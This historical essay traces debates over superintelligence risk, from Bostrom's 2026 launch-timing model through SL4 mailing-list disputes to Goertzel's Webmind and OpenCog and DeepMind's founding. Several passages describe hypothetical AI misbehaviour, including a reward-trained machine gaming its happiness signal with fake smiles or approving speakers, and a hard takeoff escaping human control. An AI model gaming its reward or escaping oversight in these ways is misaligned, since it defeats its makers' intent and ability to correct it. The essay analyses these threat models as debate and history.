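Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) worked out in detail the argument based on the interests of existing people. He was answering, among others, Yudkowsky and Soares, who had called for a worldwide halt the year before. They claimed that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. He replied that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", and put the toll at 170,000 deaths a day. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who would otherwise die, and rejected the analogy with Russian roulette.

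His first model offers only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, an average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumed that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

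(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent, but that limit depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Few people would want to launch a machine with a 97 per cent risk of killing everybody if waiting could make it safer, so Bostrom's next model includes time. A person has about one chance in 40 of dying during each year of waiting. In one example, safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, the best choice is to launch at once. If it starts at 20 per cent, the best choice is to wait about eight months, and if it starts at 50 per cent, about nine years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, and in this model waiting longer would do more harm than good.

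Bostrom's further considerations mostly changed the length of the wait, not the pattern. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, unless they expect life afterwards to be much better than life now. Old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable ones. He also expected safety research to progress fastest once researchers had the finished system to study. He summed up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developing the capability quickly and then pausing, perhaps for months or a few years, before putting it to full use.

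He wrote that the analysis did not by itself support any policy. For example, a badly run pause might push the work into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asked readers not to fixate on the numbers. People who repeated the argument did not always repeat these warnings. In issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark (2026) headed his summary with the words "so we should go for it".

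In 1998, Bostrom was prepared to wait a year for safety and Yudkowsky was in a hurry. They had since swapped positions, though the death rate had barely changed. Bostrom's views had changed less than Yudkowsky's, because his 2003 paper already contained the argument for speed. In the new paper, he left future generations for later work, which he said might never get done. By his own earlier estimate, counting them fully would make even a small gain in safety worth an enormous delay and would overturn the advice to wait only a few years.

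Some critics attacked the model on its own terms. In a footnote, Bostrom allowed that the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. One reader pointed out that the first model would then justify killing 97 per cent of people to give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Many people would see a moral difference between a gamble in which everyone faces the same odds and a plan that sacrifices most people for the rest. Average life expectancy does not reflect that difference, so it is a poor guide to whether either is acceptable.

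In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, another critic said that ordinary people also want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them. The reply was that concern for children favours waiting while concern for ageing parents counts against it, and that the focus on existing people was one part of a more complicated ethical view, worth studying separately.

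The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, called the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he found "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58, and in Bostrom's model older people have more reason than younger ones to want an early launch, but he worried that the race to superintelligence would kill him before he reached 65.

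## Disagreement and expulsion on SL4, 2003–2006

Many members of SL4 held two beliefs that gave them conflicting reasons for how to treat critics. They counted the deaths for each day the Singularity was delayed, so they had reason to resent anything that wasted a researcher's time. But they also thought a mistake in an AI's goals could kill everyone, which was a reason to value critics who might find the mistake. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued with Yudkowsky on the list for three years and later won a prize from the Singularity Institute. Another critic, the cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore, was expelled from the list after arguing with Yudkowsky in 2006.

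### Rules, required reading and Crocker's Rules

Yudkowsky decided which subjects belonged on SL4 and expected subscribers to know the basics before they posted. According to SL4's chat page, the chat room was much less formal than the mailing list and, unlike the list, "sometimes newbie-friendly". *Creating Friendly AI* was the standard introduction to AI safety until June 2006, when Yudkowsky posted a draft book chapter to replace it and asked people to redirect their links.

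The Extropians list had also tried to protect its members' time. Its 1996 rules advised newcomers to read for a while before posting, and its operators said they wanted to keep discussion "high and polite".

SL4's website also explained Crocker's Rules, a custom named after the Extropian Lee Daniel Crocker. Histre's *Crocker's Rules* quotes a version in which people who declare the rules let others "optimize their messages for information" instead of for kindness, and take full responsibility for any offence they feel. Kuhn's *I declare Crocker's Rules today* quotes a longer version, in which anyone may call those people morons "and claim to be doing [them] a favor".

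Crocker's Rules bind only the person who declares them. If Alice declares them and Bob does not, Bob can tell Alice bluntly that her plan is hopeless, but Alice must still consider Bob's feelings. Bob need not worry about whether he is insulting her, though the rules don't permit him to insult her on purpose. The Alignment Forum's *Crocker's Rules* justifies this on the grounds that rudeness can convey useful information, such as that a speaker has run out of patience. Crocker's own practice was milder. In September 1999 he told the Extropians that he tried neither to give nor to take offence, though he sometimes ranted about people "so hopelessly fragile" that they stifled communication.

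The custom suits people who fear a fatal error, because politeness can hide a serious objection. But it requires consent, and Yudkowsky was blunt with both Hibbard and Loosemore, though neither appears to have declared the rules in their main exchanges with him.

### A machine that values happiness

In 2001 Hibbard had proposed making intelligent machines safe by giving them suitable emotions instead of rules. Programmers would first train a simple machine to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build that ability into a more intelligent machine, so that human happiness rewarded it and unhappiness punished it. The machine would learn to predict what made people happy and act on those predictions. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever brings it reward.

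Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected that the Institute relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a company or government could define them to suit itself. He expected such organisations to own the most powerful computers and to build them to serve the organisations' goals, such as profit or military power. He thought only a strong public movement and government regulation could prevent this.

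Yudkowsky replied on 10 May that few people wanted to destroy the world on purpose, and that "the problem is people doing it by accident". He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could also give it values that fairly represented humanity, and that anyone who didn't know how would get a machine that did something else. So people who fought over an AI's values were, he wrote, only "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He accepted the complaint about undefined words, called his theory "confessedly incomplete" and agreed that the gap was alarming.

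Hibbard and Yudkowsky both thought the wrong AI could be catastrophic. In a message of 26 May, Hibbard put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1. But he expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, which would give governments time to inspect designs. Yudkowsky worried that a machine might improve itself too quickly for inspection. Their dispute about politics depended partly on how fast AI would improve, a question Hanson and Yudkowsky had left unsettled in 1998.

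Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity, saying that no supporter of regulation had yet done so. Hibbard drafted one on 29 May. It would require any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, to start with human happiness as its only value. Designers would have to convince inspectors that they had complied. Powerful chips could detect their use in large clusters and shut down unless they had an inspection certificate, and an international body would coordinate enforcement, as one does for nuclear technology. Yudkowsky now supports monitoring chips too, but as part of a halt to AI development.

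At the time, Yudkowsky attacked the value Hibbard wanted to make compulsory. He wrote that a drug that produced euphoria would satisfy it, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". While the machine was weak, its best way to see happy faces would be to please real people, so it would appear to work. Once it was powerful enough to replace them, it could manufacture far more happy faces than humanity could supply. On this argument, a successful test of a weak machine would not show whether a powerful one was safe.

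Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would learn to connect happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but he had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording". This example supports Yudkowsky's argument more than Hibbard's. Hibbard presumably cared about his wife herself, and he could hear in her voice how she was. A machine rewarded for the sound alone might have no reason to care about the person making it.

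Yudkowsky said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design, which he called "of course, invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that prohibiting reinforcement learning would make AI safe "by eliminating intelligence".

Durant Schoon was gentler. He praised Hibbard's good intentions and thanked him for joining the discussion, but warned that "everything we know and cherish" could depend on preparing for a sudden takeoff. He also guessed that Hibbard might prefer his own approach because it was easier. Hibbard retorted that speculating about his motives was certainly an easier way to argue against him.

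Hibbard later wrote that the Institute's contempt for democracy reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. Yudkowsky had said that Congress could not understand how little it knew, but a person can doubt that legislators are able to judge an AI design and still think the public's interests matter. Yudkowsky said he wanted an AI that represented the whole species.

### Smiles and smiley faces

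The Institute adopted a newer theory in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, called it an improvement because it no longer depended on undefined words, but he still thought it neglected politics. The following May, Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked whether the Institute intended to build AI first and "take over the world before governments have time to react" and, if not, how anyone would enforce its design without governments.

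In June 2006 Hibbard found that Yudkowsky's draft chapter used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of failure. Yudkowsky had asked whether a superintelligence with the values Hibbard proposed would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had linked his idea to a primitive neural network he had never proposed using. He also said Yudkowsky had assumed a superintelligence would be too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person, and had ignored a revised proposal Hibbard published in 2004.

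The neural network came from a story about the US Army. Researchers wanted a program to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, but the weather differed between the pictures with tanks and those without, and the program learned to recognise cloudy days instead. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that he could not find a first-hand report of the story, so it may be a legend, but the problem he used it to illustrate does not depend on whether it happened.

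Yudkowsky explained the problem on 12 June by separating the ability to tell two things apart from the choice of how to classify them. Suppose programmers show a machine three human smiles as good examples, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car as bad ones. Two rules fit these examples equally well. One classifies only smiling humans as good, and the other classifies anything shaped like a smile as good. The rules give different results only when the machine encounters a smiley face, which was not in its training. A more powerful machine can easily see that a smiley face is not a human, but it cannot learn from the examples that the difference matters.

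In Hibbard's revised proposal, the machine would keep learning what counted as human happiness and would be rewarded when people agreed with what it had learned. Yudkowsky thought this moved the problem without solving it, because the machine might build tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard answered that people agree almost unanimously about what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if it was rewarded for doing so.

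Hibbard had good reason to expect that a superintelligence could learn what people meant. But Bostrom's 1998 objection also applied to Hibbard's machine, because it could predict people's judgements perfectly and still pursue whatever its reward actually measured. Yudkowsky was now making a similar objection to someone else, and he admitted that he had himself spent some years judging a machine's stupidity by how far it strayed from what humans wanted. His example shows that good results on the training examples, and greater intelligence afterwards, do not rule out this failure. It does not show that every reinforcement learner must fail in this way, as Hibbard had asked him to demonstrate.

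Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he thought the proposal would destroy the world. But before discussing its merits, he promised to add a footnote linking to any reply Hibbard wrote, and he asked readers on four mailing lists what they thought was fair. He said he had chosen to quote Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and he preferred a journal article to emails written in half an hour. He added that *Creating Friendly AI* was also a legitimate example of what not to do. Hibbard would have preferred a quotation from his 2004 paper, but he accepted the footnote, and a published version of the text included it.

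Hibbard describes what happened afterwards on his web page, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*. In September 2012 he published a note called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column". That December his paper on avoiding unintended AI behaviour won the Institute's prize for the best safety paper at a conference, and he became a research associate of the Institute. He kept his political views, writing in 2016 that he had long considered the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones.

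### The removal of Richard Loosemore

Loosemore's dispute with Yudkowsky began with a discussion of popular predictions about the future. In May 2006 list member Bob Seidensticker asked whether people on SL4 should do something about irresponsible predictions. Yudkowsky replied that repairing popular futurism would take his whole life, and that he had "larger fish to fry". In the same discussion he posted part of a chapter about errors in judging global risks.

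The extract described the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told students about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had been concerned about social justice. They asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent of 142 students chose the second answer. That answer cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

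In *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, Loosemore (2006) replied that people interpret questions by guessing what the speaker means. When "bank teller" appears beside "feminist bank teller", a listener may take it to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and then the popular answer is reasonable. He admitted that this was only a possible explanation and still needed testing.

The extract also described an experiment in which this explanation could not apply. One group of students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than a thousand people. A separate group estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood, and gave higher figures. Loosemore suggested that the first group had never thought of earthquakes. That may be why their estimates were lower, but underestimating the chance of a flood because you overlooked one of its causes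 is still an error.

Loosemore ended his reply to Yudkowsky with two general questions about researchers who shared Yudkowsky's approach to AI. If they believed that thought ought to consist of probability judgements, he asked, would they notice evidence that human minds did something more powerful? And if they noticed it, could they bear to give up their worldview?

By late August the argument was about who was competent to discuss the subject. Yudkowsky had told Loosemore that experiments had disproved his explanation long ago, and that he should read the literature before inventing his own interpretations. Loosemore then tried another of the experiments, which involved judging the probability of strings of the letters G and R, and gave a wrong answer. He explained that he had been in a hurry and had compared the proportions of the letters without noticing that one string was shorter. Yudkowsky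 pointed out in his 25 August reply that this was both the standard result and the standard explanation, which is that people judge by resemblance when they should judge probability.

Loosemore had defended his knowledge by naming psychologists he had discussed these issues with and others who he said would disagree with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky looked up two of the names, found no papers on heuristics and biases (the study of mental shortcuts and the errors they cause), and concluded that Loosemore did not know the field existed. He began the message by addressing Loosemore as "you" but ended it by telling everyone else that "Richard" was "rather ignorant and rather unaware of it". He repeated his original advice, "RTFM", a rude way of telling someone to read the manual.

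Yudkowsky was right that Loosemore's answer was wrong, and he could reasonably expect someone disputing a large body of experiments to know its main results. But he overstated his conclusion. Loosemore had discussed Tversky and Kahneman's studies in May and had given his view of the literature's usual assumptions. Loosemore's list also included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who study human judgement, and Yudkowsky did not mention checking their work. Loosemore complained that he had never made the argument Yudkowsky attacked.

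The next evening, Loosemore (2006) sent the list at least the ninth part of *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, a collection of his old messages. It repeated his argument from May almost word for word, under the new title "What Happens When Humans are Not Perfectly Rational?" He may have wanted members to see what he had actually said, but everyone on the list received well over a thousand words that were already in the archive.

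Loosemore was banned from SL4 at about this time. In a later online argument, a supporter of the Institute linked to the list's archive for August 2006 and said that his messages were dishonest and had led to the ban. Loosemore rejected this as an attack on his character and pointed to his university teaching and a paper he had written with Ben Goertzel. He also accused the Institute of suppressing dissent regardless of its scientific merit.

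Neither the message of 25 August nor the repost the following evening contains a ban or a warning, so it is unconfirmed who made the decision, what reason they gave at the time and how other members reacted. If Yudkowsky decided alone, he was judging his own quarrel with Loosemore. That would have been a good reason to ask somebody else to decide, even if Loosemore had behaved badly.

### High stakes or an ordinary quarrel

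The messages support an ordinary explanation for Loosemore's expulsion better than one based on fear of a fatal mistake. If that fear had made SL4 intolerant, Hibbard would have been a more likely target. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's design would kill everyone, and Hibbard wanted governments to impose it by law. Yet Yudkowsky answered him at length and published a link to his rebuttal. Loosemore's quarrel concerned a psychology experiment, and in the message of 25 August Yudkowsky accused him of ignorance without mentioning any danger to humanity. However, these are only two cases, and they would not include critics who left quietly.

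The stakes had more effect on the way members argued. When Yudkowsky told Hibbard that his proposal led to "predictable kills", he treated a technical error as something close to negligence. His belief in the stakes also gave him a reason to explain the error carefully, because Hibbard or a reader might otherwise build the machine. But it could also make him impatient. In May 2006 he put his "larger fish" ahead of correcting the public, and in June he told Hibbard that he needed to move on.

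Administrators also lost patience with members on lists where nothing comparable was at stake. According to The Signpost's *Mailing list moderation efforts hiked* (2005), administrators of the English Wikipedia's list began screening messages from disruptive members that year instead of banning them outright. On a list about OpenID, a system for logging in to websites, an administrator banned a member for 30 days after several requests to be more respectful. In *On the banning of Santosh*, Fuelling (2009) asked for the ban to be reversed immediately, arguing that readers could ignore messages they disliked. Another subscriber doubted that administrators should judge behaviour at all.

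A similar protest took place four months before Loosemore's last argument on SL4. Van Sickle (2006), in *Arbitraily Banning Maintainers From Mailing Lists*, objected to bans on the list for Cygwin, which lets people use Unix software on Windows. The list's administrator had banned three people during his time in charge, all for refusing to stop sending off-topic messages.

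## Ben Goertzel and others who drew different conclusions from the same belief

Ben Goertzel, who once wrote a paper with Loosemore, also expected machines to surpass human intelligence and transform the world. He thought the best way to deal with the danger was to build and study early versions of them. Peter Voss and Shane Legg, who knew Goertzel, started companies to build such machines. The Singularity Institute refused to begin an AI project without proof that it would be safe, yet it helped pay for one of Goertzel's projects. Yudkowsky's circle also helped Legg's company find its first large investor.

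### *The Extropian Creed*

Goertzel had taught mathematics, psychology and computer science at universities and was running an AI company in New York when he published *The Extropian Creed* in September 2000. He thought the Extropians had considered parts of the future more thoroughly than almost anyone, and he shared their anger at governments that stopped people from experimenting on their own minds and bodies. But he considered the libertarian philosophy they attached to transhumanism simplistic and lacking in compassion.

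His main example was an exchange from 1993, in which the writer Mark Dery asked the roboticist Hans Moravec about the social and economic effects of robots. Moravec called these effects "largely irrelevant", because people were going to be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of life on Earth, and what mattered in the long run was what was left over. When Dery said he would not compare extinct reptiles with people at the bottom of society, Moravec replied that he would.

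Goertzel accepted that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, and he noted that Max More had described the ideal Extropian as benevolent. But he found so little in Extropian writing about how technology's benefits would reach poor people that he wondered how seriously anyone took the question. He imagined a distant future in which cyborg despots sold air by the cubic metre and quoted old Extropian texts to show that humans were obsolete anyway.

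One interview is weak evidence about a whole movement, but Goertzel's charge also fits Den Otter's plan for a club that upgraded its own members and Yudkowsky's earlier willingness to see humanity die creating something greater. However, Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles*, from the same year as Goertzel's essay, excluded anyone who wanted to leave the majority behind. Members who expected the Singularity disagreed about whether it had to benefit everyone.

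Goertzel had raised the subject on the list himself four or five years earlier, proposing that compassion was an ethical universal and that not all human dealings were, or should be, economic. He hoped for a deep discussion, but by his account he got some insults and some refutations in the style of the novelist Ayn Rand before the members returned to their previous topics. He left when his 30 free days ended and the list would have charged him an annual fee. These messages probably date from the years missing from the public archives, so readers have only his version of the replies.

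He also argued that Extropianism offered its followers a simple, optimistic view of the world and a community that shared it. He thought it avoided the ambiguities of human life by making extreme claims. Yet in the same essay he wrote that the movement was not an orthodoxy and had room for much variety. The 1998 debate supports his point about variety, since More himself had doubted that a Singularity would be sudden.

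### Alexander Chislenko

Goertzel based much of his argument about simple certainties on Alexander Chislenko, known as Sasha, the only Extropian he had known well. Chislenko had left the Soviet Union convinced that government was almost entirely evil. He designed software that recommends things to people based on the ratings of others with similar tastes, and led a team that built some of his designs at Firefly, a company Microsoft later bought. He saw this work as a way for people to improve one another's thinking.

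According to Goertzel, Chislenko's conduct did not match his stated philosophy. Chislenko once said, only half joking, that people who could not pay for air should suffocate, but he gave his ideas away online and helped younger researchers without asking for anything in return.

After Chislenko died by suicide in 2000, Goertzel wondered whether it had been an act of "philosophical despair". He thought his friend might have lost hope that the world would ever reward his ideas, or that the future he wanted would come soon enough. Goertzel wrote that the more direct cause turned out to be a complicated and painful romantic relationship.

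Goertzel knew Chislenko personally, but his first explanation of Chislenko's death was wrong. He reached it easily because he already had a theory about what Extropianism did to people. A stranger reading old emails would have even less reason to trust such an explanation, and Goertzel's second account is still one friend's view of another person's life. Yudkowsky had used the same death differently, hoping it would remind members what they were fighting for. Neither man's use of the death is evidence about what belief in the Singularity does to people.

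Goertzel cautioned against creating a psychology of Extropians from one example, and added that many of them had happy personal lives. But he did not fully follow his own warning, because he still found it attractive to suppose that the philosophy had relieved Chislenko of the confusion of everyday relationships, and that this revealed its general function. In the 1998 debate, Chislenko did not seem to need simple answers. He had come to expect gradual change, and he doubted that faster hardware alone would produce intelligence. He could also work with people whose views differed widely, as he did that year when he joined More, Bostrom, den Otter and others in writing *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998).

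### How Extropians answered such criticism

More replied to a similar critic that year. In June, Erik Davis had written about the "adolescent" philosophy of Extropianism for the online magazine FeedMag. More soon wrote a defence, and the magazine posted it on its website in December, as Russell (2000) told the list in *Max More Article in FeedMag*.

*Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) presented the philosophy as an "evolving framework" for improving the human condition. It described extropy as a metaphor for everything that helps people flourish, not a real force. More clearly rejected fixed doctrine, but this did not answer Goertzel's complaint, which was mostly about what Extropians chose to emphasise and how they reacted to a newcomer who mentioned compassion.

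Members disagreed about whether libertarian politics was essential. In October 2000 Samantha Atkins demanded to know where it was written that Extropians were libertarians by definition. Perry Metzger answered that libertarianism had distinguished the list's members from "random transhumans" when he set it up. Newstrom (2000), in *Are Extropians Libertarian?*, sided with Metzger and quoted the list's welcome message from 1993. Goertzel wanted a "humanist transhumanism" without the libertarian politics, and Atkins's objection suggests he would have found some allies on the list if he had stayed.

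### Webmind

Goertzel's criticism of the Extropians did not make him less ambitious about AI. In 1997 he left a research post in Australia to start a company in the United States. He and five co-founders set out to create and sell the first truly intelligent computer program. He hoped it would read the internet, understand much of it and help turn the whole network into a "global brain".

Goertzel's *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001) described how the Webmind AI Engine was supposed to work. The engine consisted of many small programs called agents, which looked for patterns in data and in one another. Some agents found loose associations between ideas, and others used those associations to guide logical reasoning. A process that imitated natural selection formed new concepts, and the reasoning agents then evaluated them.

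The team came to believe that this system would only be a baby and they would have to teach it. It would learn the meaning of words by comparing human experiences with its own. For example, it might understand moving to a new house by analogy with moving files between directories. Goertzel therefore expected people to influence the machine's development for a long time after switching it on, whereas Yudkowsky's plans focused on what happened when a program began to rewrite itself.

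Goertzel also raised money differently. The first funds came from the family of his co-founder Lisa Pazer and were enough for a few months. After the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about the company, some of its wealthy readers invested. A partner at a venture capital firm then told potential backers that the company was the best "cocktail party investment" they would ever see, because they would either become incredibly rich or be able to tell people about a really interesting swindle. A few investors understood the project, but Goertzel thought most saw clever people doing something exciting during an internet boom.

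Investors could therefore pay for an attempt at superhuman AI without believing that the fate of humanity depended on it. At one point Webmind had 130 employees, 60 of them in Brazil, while the Singularity Institute was paying only Yudkowsky. But the investors expected products. Webmind's program for predicting financial markets was almost impossible to sell, because so many frauds and deluded experts were offering the same thing. Its software for sorting documents had only a few customers.

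By early 2001, the team had a version of the AI Engine with all its parts and more than 750,000 lines of code, but it was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to begin teaching it. The boom had also ended. An overseas media company withdrew from an investment after eight months of negotiation, and part of a replacement deal collapsed. Webmind, which had scheduled human-level AI for the middle of 2002, closed on 2 April 2001.

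Goertzel blamed bad luck, weak marketing and a failure to turn the research into products quickly enough. He still believed the thinking machine was three-quarters finished, an estimate nobody could verify because nobody had ever finished one. By his own account, the team had also believed in 1999 that real intelligence was very close, shortly before deciding to rebuild the program's core.

The company's collapse hurt many people besides its founder. Goertzel and the other technical executives spent weeks choosing which friends to dismiss, and some of the friendships ended. Employees who had come to New York on work visas faced having to leave the country. The Brazilian staff, who knew little about the financial trouble, learned from a short email that it was their last day.

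A few dozen Brazilians and a handful of Americans kept working on the AI Engine without pay. Some lived on savings or a spouse's income, and others took jobs and worked on the program on evenings and weekends. They gave up far more than most of the Singularity Institute's supporters did. Goertzel attributed their loyalty to their closeness to the work. He wrote that they could feel its momentum, while people further from the engineering resented the time and money it had consumed. He did not mention the daily death toll or the survival of humanity as their reason.

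In June 2001, less than three months after the closure, Goertzel was looking for investors again. *Cognitive Bioscience* (Goertzel, 2001), a message to SL4, described a new firm that would use Webmind's technology to analyse data about genes and proteins. He had discussed it with several members at the Extropians' conference the week before. He was offering believers a chance to make money, which the Institute was not.

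Goertzel did consider the ethics of what he was building. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) discusses how to manage technology and society through the coming transformation, and contrasts an "AI Buddha" with an "AI Big Brother". He wanted an AI that would respect people's choices. But he kept trying to build an AI at his company, by then called Novamente, while he worked on the theory.

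### Voss, Legg and "artificial general intelligence"

Peter Voss came to AI after succeeding in business. He trained in electronics, moved into software and, according to The Atlas Society's *Peter Voss*, took a company from nothing to a stock-market listing with 400 people in seven years. He then studied intelligence and decided he was ready to build prototypes. The profile *About Peter Voss* says he founded Adaptive A.I. Inc. in December 2001 to develop a general-purpose AI that could succeed commercially.

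In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) defined general intelligence as the ability to learn anything. A machine would need to acquire many kinds of knowledge by itself and improve its own thinking through self-directed learning. This had something in common with Yudkowsky's seed AI, but Voss went straight from a design to starting a company. He launched a second firm, Smart Action, in 2008 to sell the technology, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Peter Voss*.

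Shane Legg, a New Zealander, had worked for Goertzel at Webmind and worked at Voss's company in the early 2000s. Around 2002, Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about attempts to create broadly capable machines. Its working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel expected that to annoy other researchers. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalled that Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence", now usually shortened to AGI, but Voss told Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg had chosen the phrase together. None of them knew that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used it in 1997.

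Legg then took the academic route that Hal Finney had recommended to Yudkowsky. According to Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*, he completed a doctorate at the University of Lugano in 2008 under the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, with a thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*. That year, in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he told Yudkowsky that a group that insisted on solving Friendliness first would probably lose the race. He also warned that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things.

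Legg took the danger seriously too. On 31 October 2009, he spoke about superintelligence to 50 people at a transhumanist meeting in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports that he ended with a slide on what he called the "Halloween Scenario", which might happen in the early 2020s. The following year, Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He decided to help build AI even though he could imagine it going very badly, because he did not expect other researchers to wait.

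### The Summit and DeepMind's first large investor

The Singularity Institute had begun to hold an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which gave it a way to introduce people with ideas to people with money. More than 800 people attended the fourth summit, in New York in October 2009, and a weekend ticket cost $498, according to Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009).

The speakers at the 2009 Summit included Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and Stephen Wolfram, whose isolation Anders Sandberg had once cited as a warning to Yudkowsky. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and one of the Institute's largest donors, spoke as well. The Institute also invited people who rejected its views. Goertzel spoke at several Summits and praised the organisers for their openness.

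Legg and Hassabis met Thiel in 2010 through Yudkowsky and the Summit, an event held by an organisation that would not build AI before proving it safe. Thiel became DeepMind's first large investor, so the Summit had helped to start one of the most important companies building AI. Google later bought DeepMind, and Legg became its chief AGI scientist.

Yudkowsky could have defended the introduction by arguing that somebody would build powerful AI anyway, and that it was better if the builders included someone who worried about it. This is reasonable if the worried people can slow their company down or make its product safer. But a well-funded newcomer also gives its rivals a reason to hurry. The Institute's rule covered only its own projects, so it gave no guidance about helping anyone else's.

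The Institute had already supported an AGI builder more directly in 2008, when it joined Novamente in paying to start OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project, and he took the title of Director of Research. The Institute lost interest in OpenCog after Tyler Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar, and Goertzel gave up the title and became an adviser. The Institute may have considered OpenCog too primitive for its 2004 policy to apply. In 2010, people who had absorbed the Institute's arguments were telling Goertzel that OpenCog could kill everyone.

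### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel had written about his work on his blog, and readers influenced by the Institute filled the comments with objections. Several hoped OpenCog would fail. One told him that going ahead without being completely certain an AGI was safe amounted to "committing the Holocaust".

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, answered them on 29 October. By the "Scary Idea" he meant the claim that anyone who built advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably wipe out humanity. He agreed that AGI might do so. What he rejected was the claim that this was highly likely. He said he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he assembled one from things he had often heard:

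1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could quickly lose its respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to increase its own intelligence enormously, and people will have little hope of stopping it. He called this a "hard takeoff".
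4. Unless the design is provably friendly, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a machine that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel found the first premise plausible but was not convinced. He thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds, though he was no more sure of this than of its opposite. He rejected the second premise because human values had already changed a great deal and taken many forms without collapsing. On the third, he thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AGI had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. He was not confident about what would follow a takeoff, and believed that experiments with early systems would help people find out.

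He also doubted that anyone could provide the proof. A mathematical proof about a program relies on assumptions about the physical world, which scientists might later revise. Nobody knew how to turn "safety" into an exact goal. And he suspected that any mind able to run on realistic computers would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe but would need far too much computing power to be practical.

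Goertzel proposed building simple AGIs such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and video game characters, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity could then decide together whether to continue, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He feared malicious people misusing early systems more than he feared the systems suddenly taking over.

Goertzel's distinction between a possible disaster and a likely one is important, but it does not settle what to do. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a hard takeoff, and a 30 per cent chance that such a takeoff kills everyone. The risk of extinction is then 9 per cent. Someone could agree with Goertzel that extinction was unlikely and still accept a long delay to remove most of that risk. His better argument was that waiting for a proof might not remove the risk, because the proof might never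 come and other people would not stop working on AI.

Goertzel also argued that delaying AGI could do harm. He wrote that advanced AGI could help cure diseases, so he was tempted to tell his critics that by avoiding it "you're killing my grandma". He was mocking their style of argument, but he meant the point about disease. Yudkowsky had made much the same case for haste in 2000.

### The replies

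LessWrong members discussed the post in a thread titled *Ben Goertzel*, and not all of them defended the Institute. One was surprised that Goertzel had needed to construct the argument, since his version matched what the commenter had been reading on the site. Another replied that if nobody could link to a single well-organised statement of the argument, the Institute should urgently write one.

Some replies improved on Goertzel's statement of the premises. One commenter explained that fragile values were a problem mainly because programmers would find them very hard to put in correctly, and less because a machine would drift away from them. Another compared an AGI to ordinary software, where untested parts nearly always contain bugs. A program that rewrote itself would probably have bugs in the parts meant to keep it from killing everyone. If it was supposed to fix its own mistakes, it would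 also have to share its makers' definition of a mistake.

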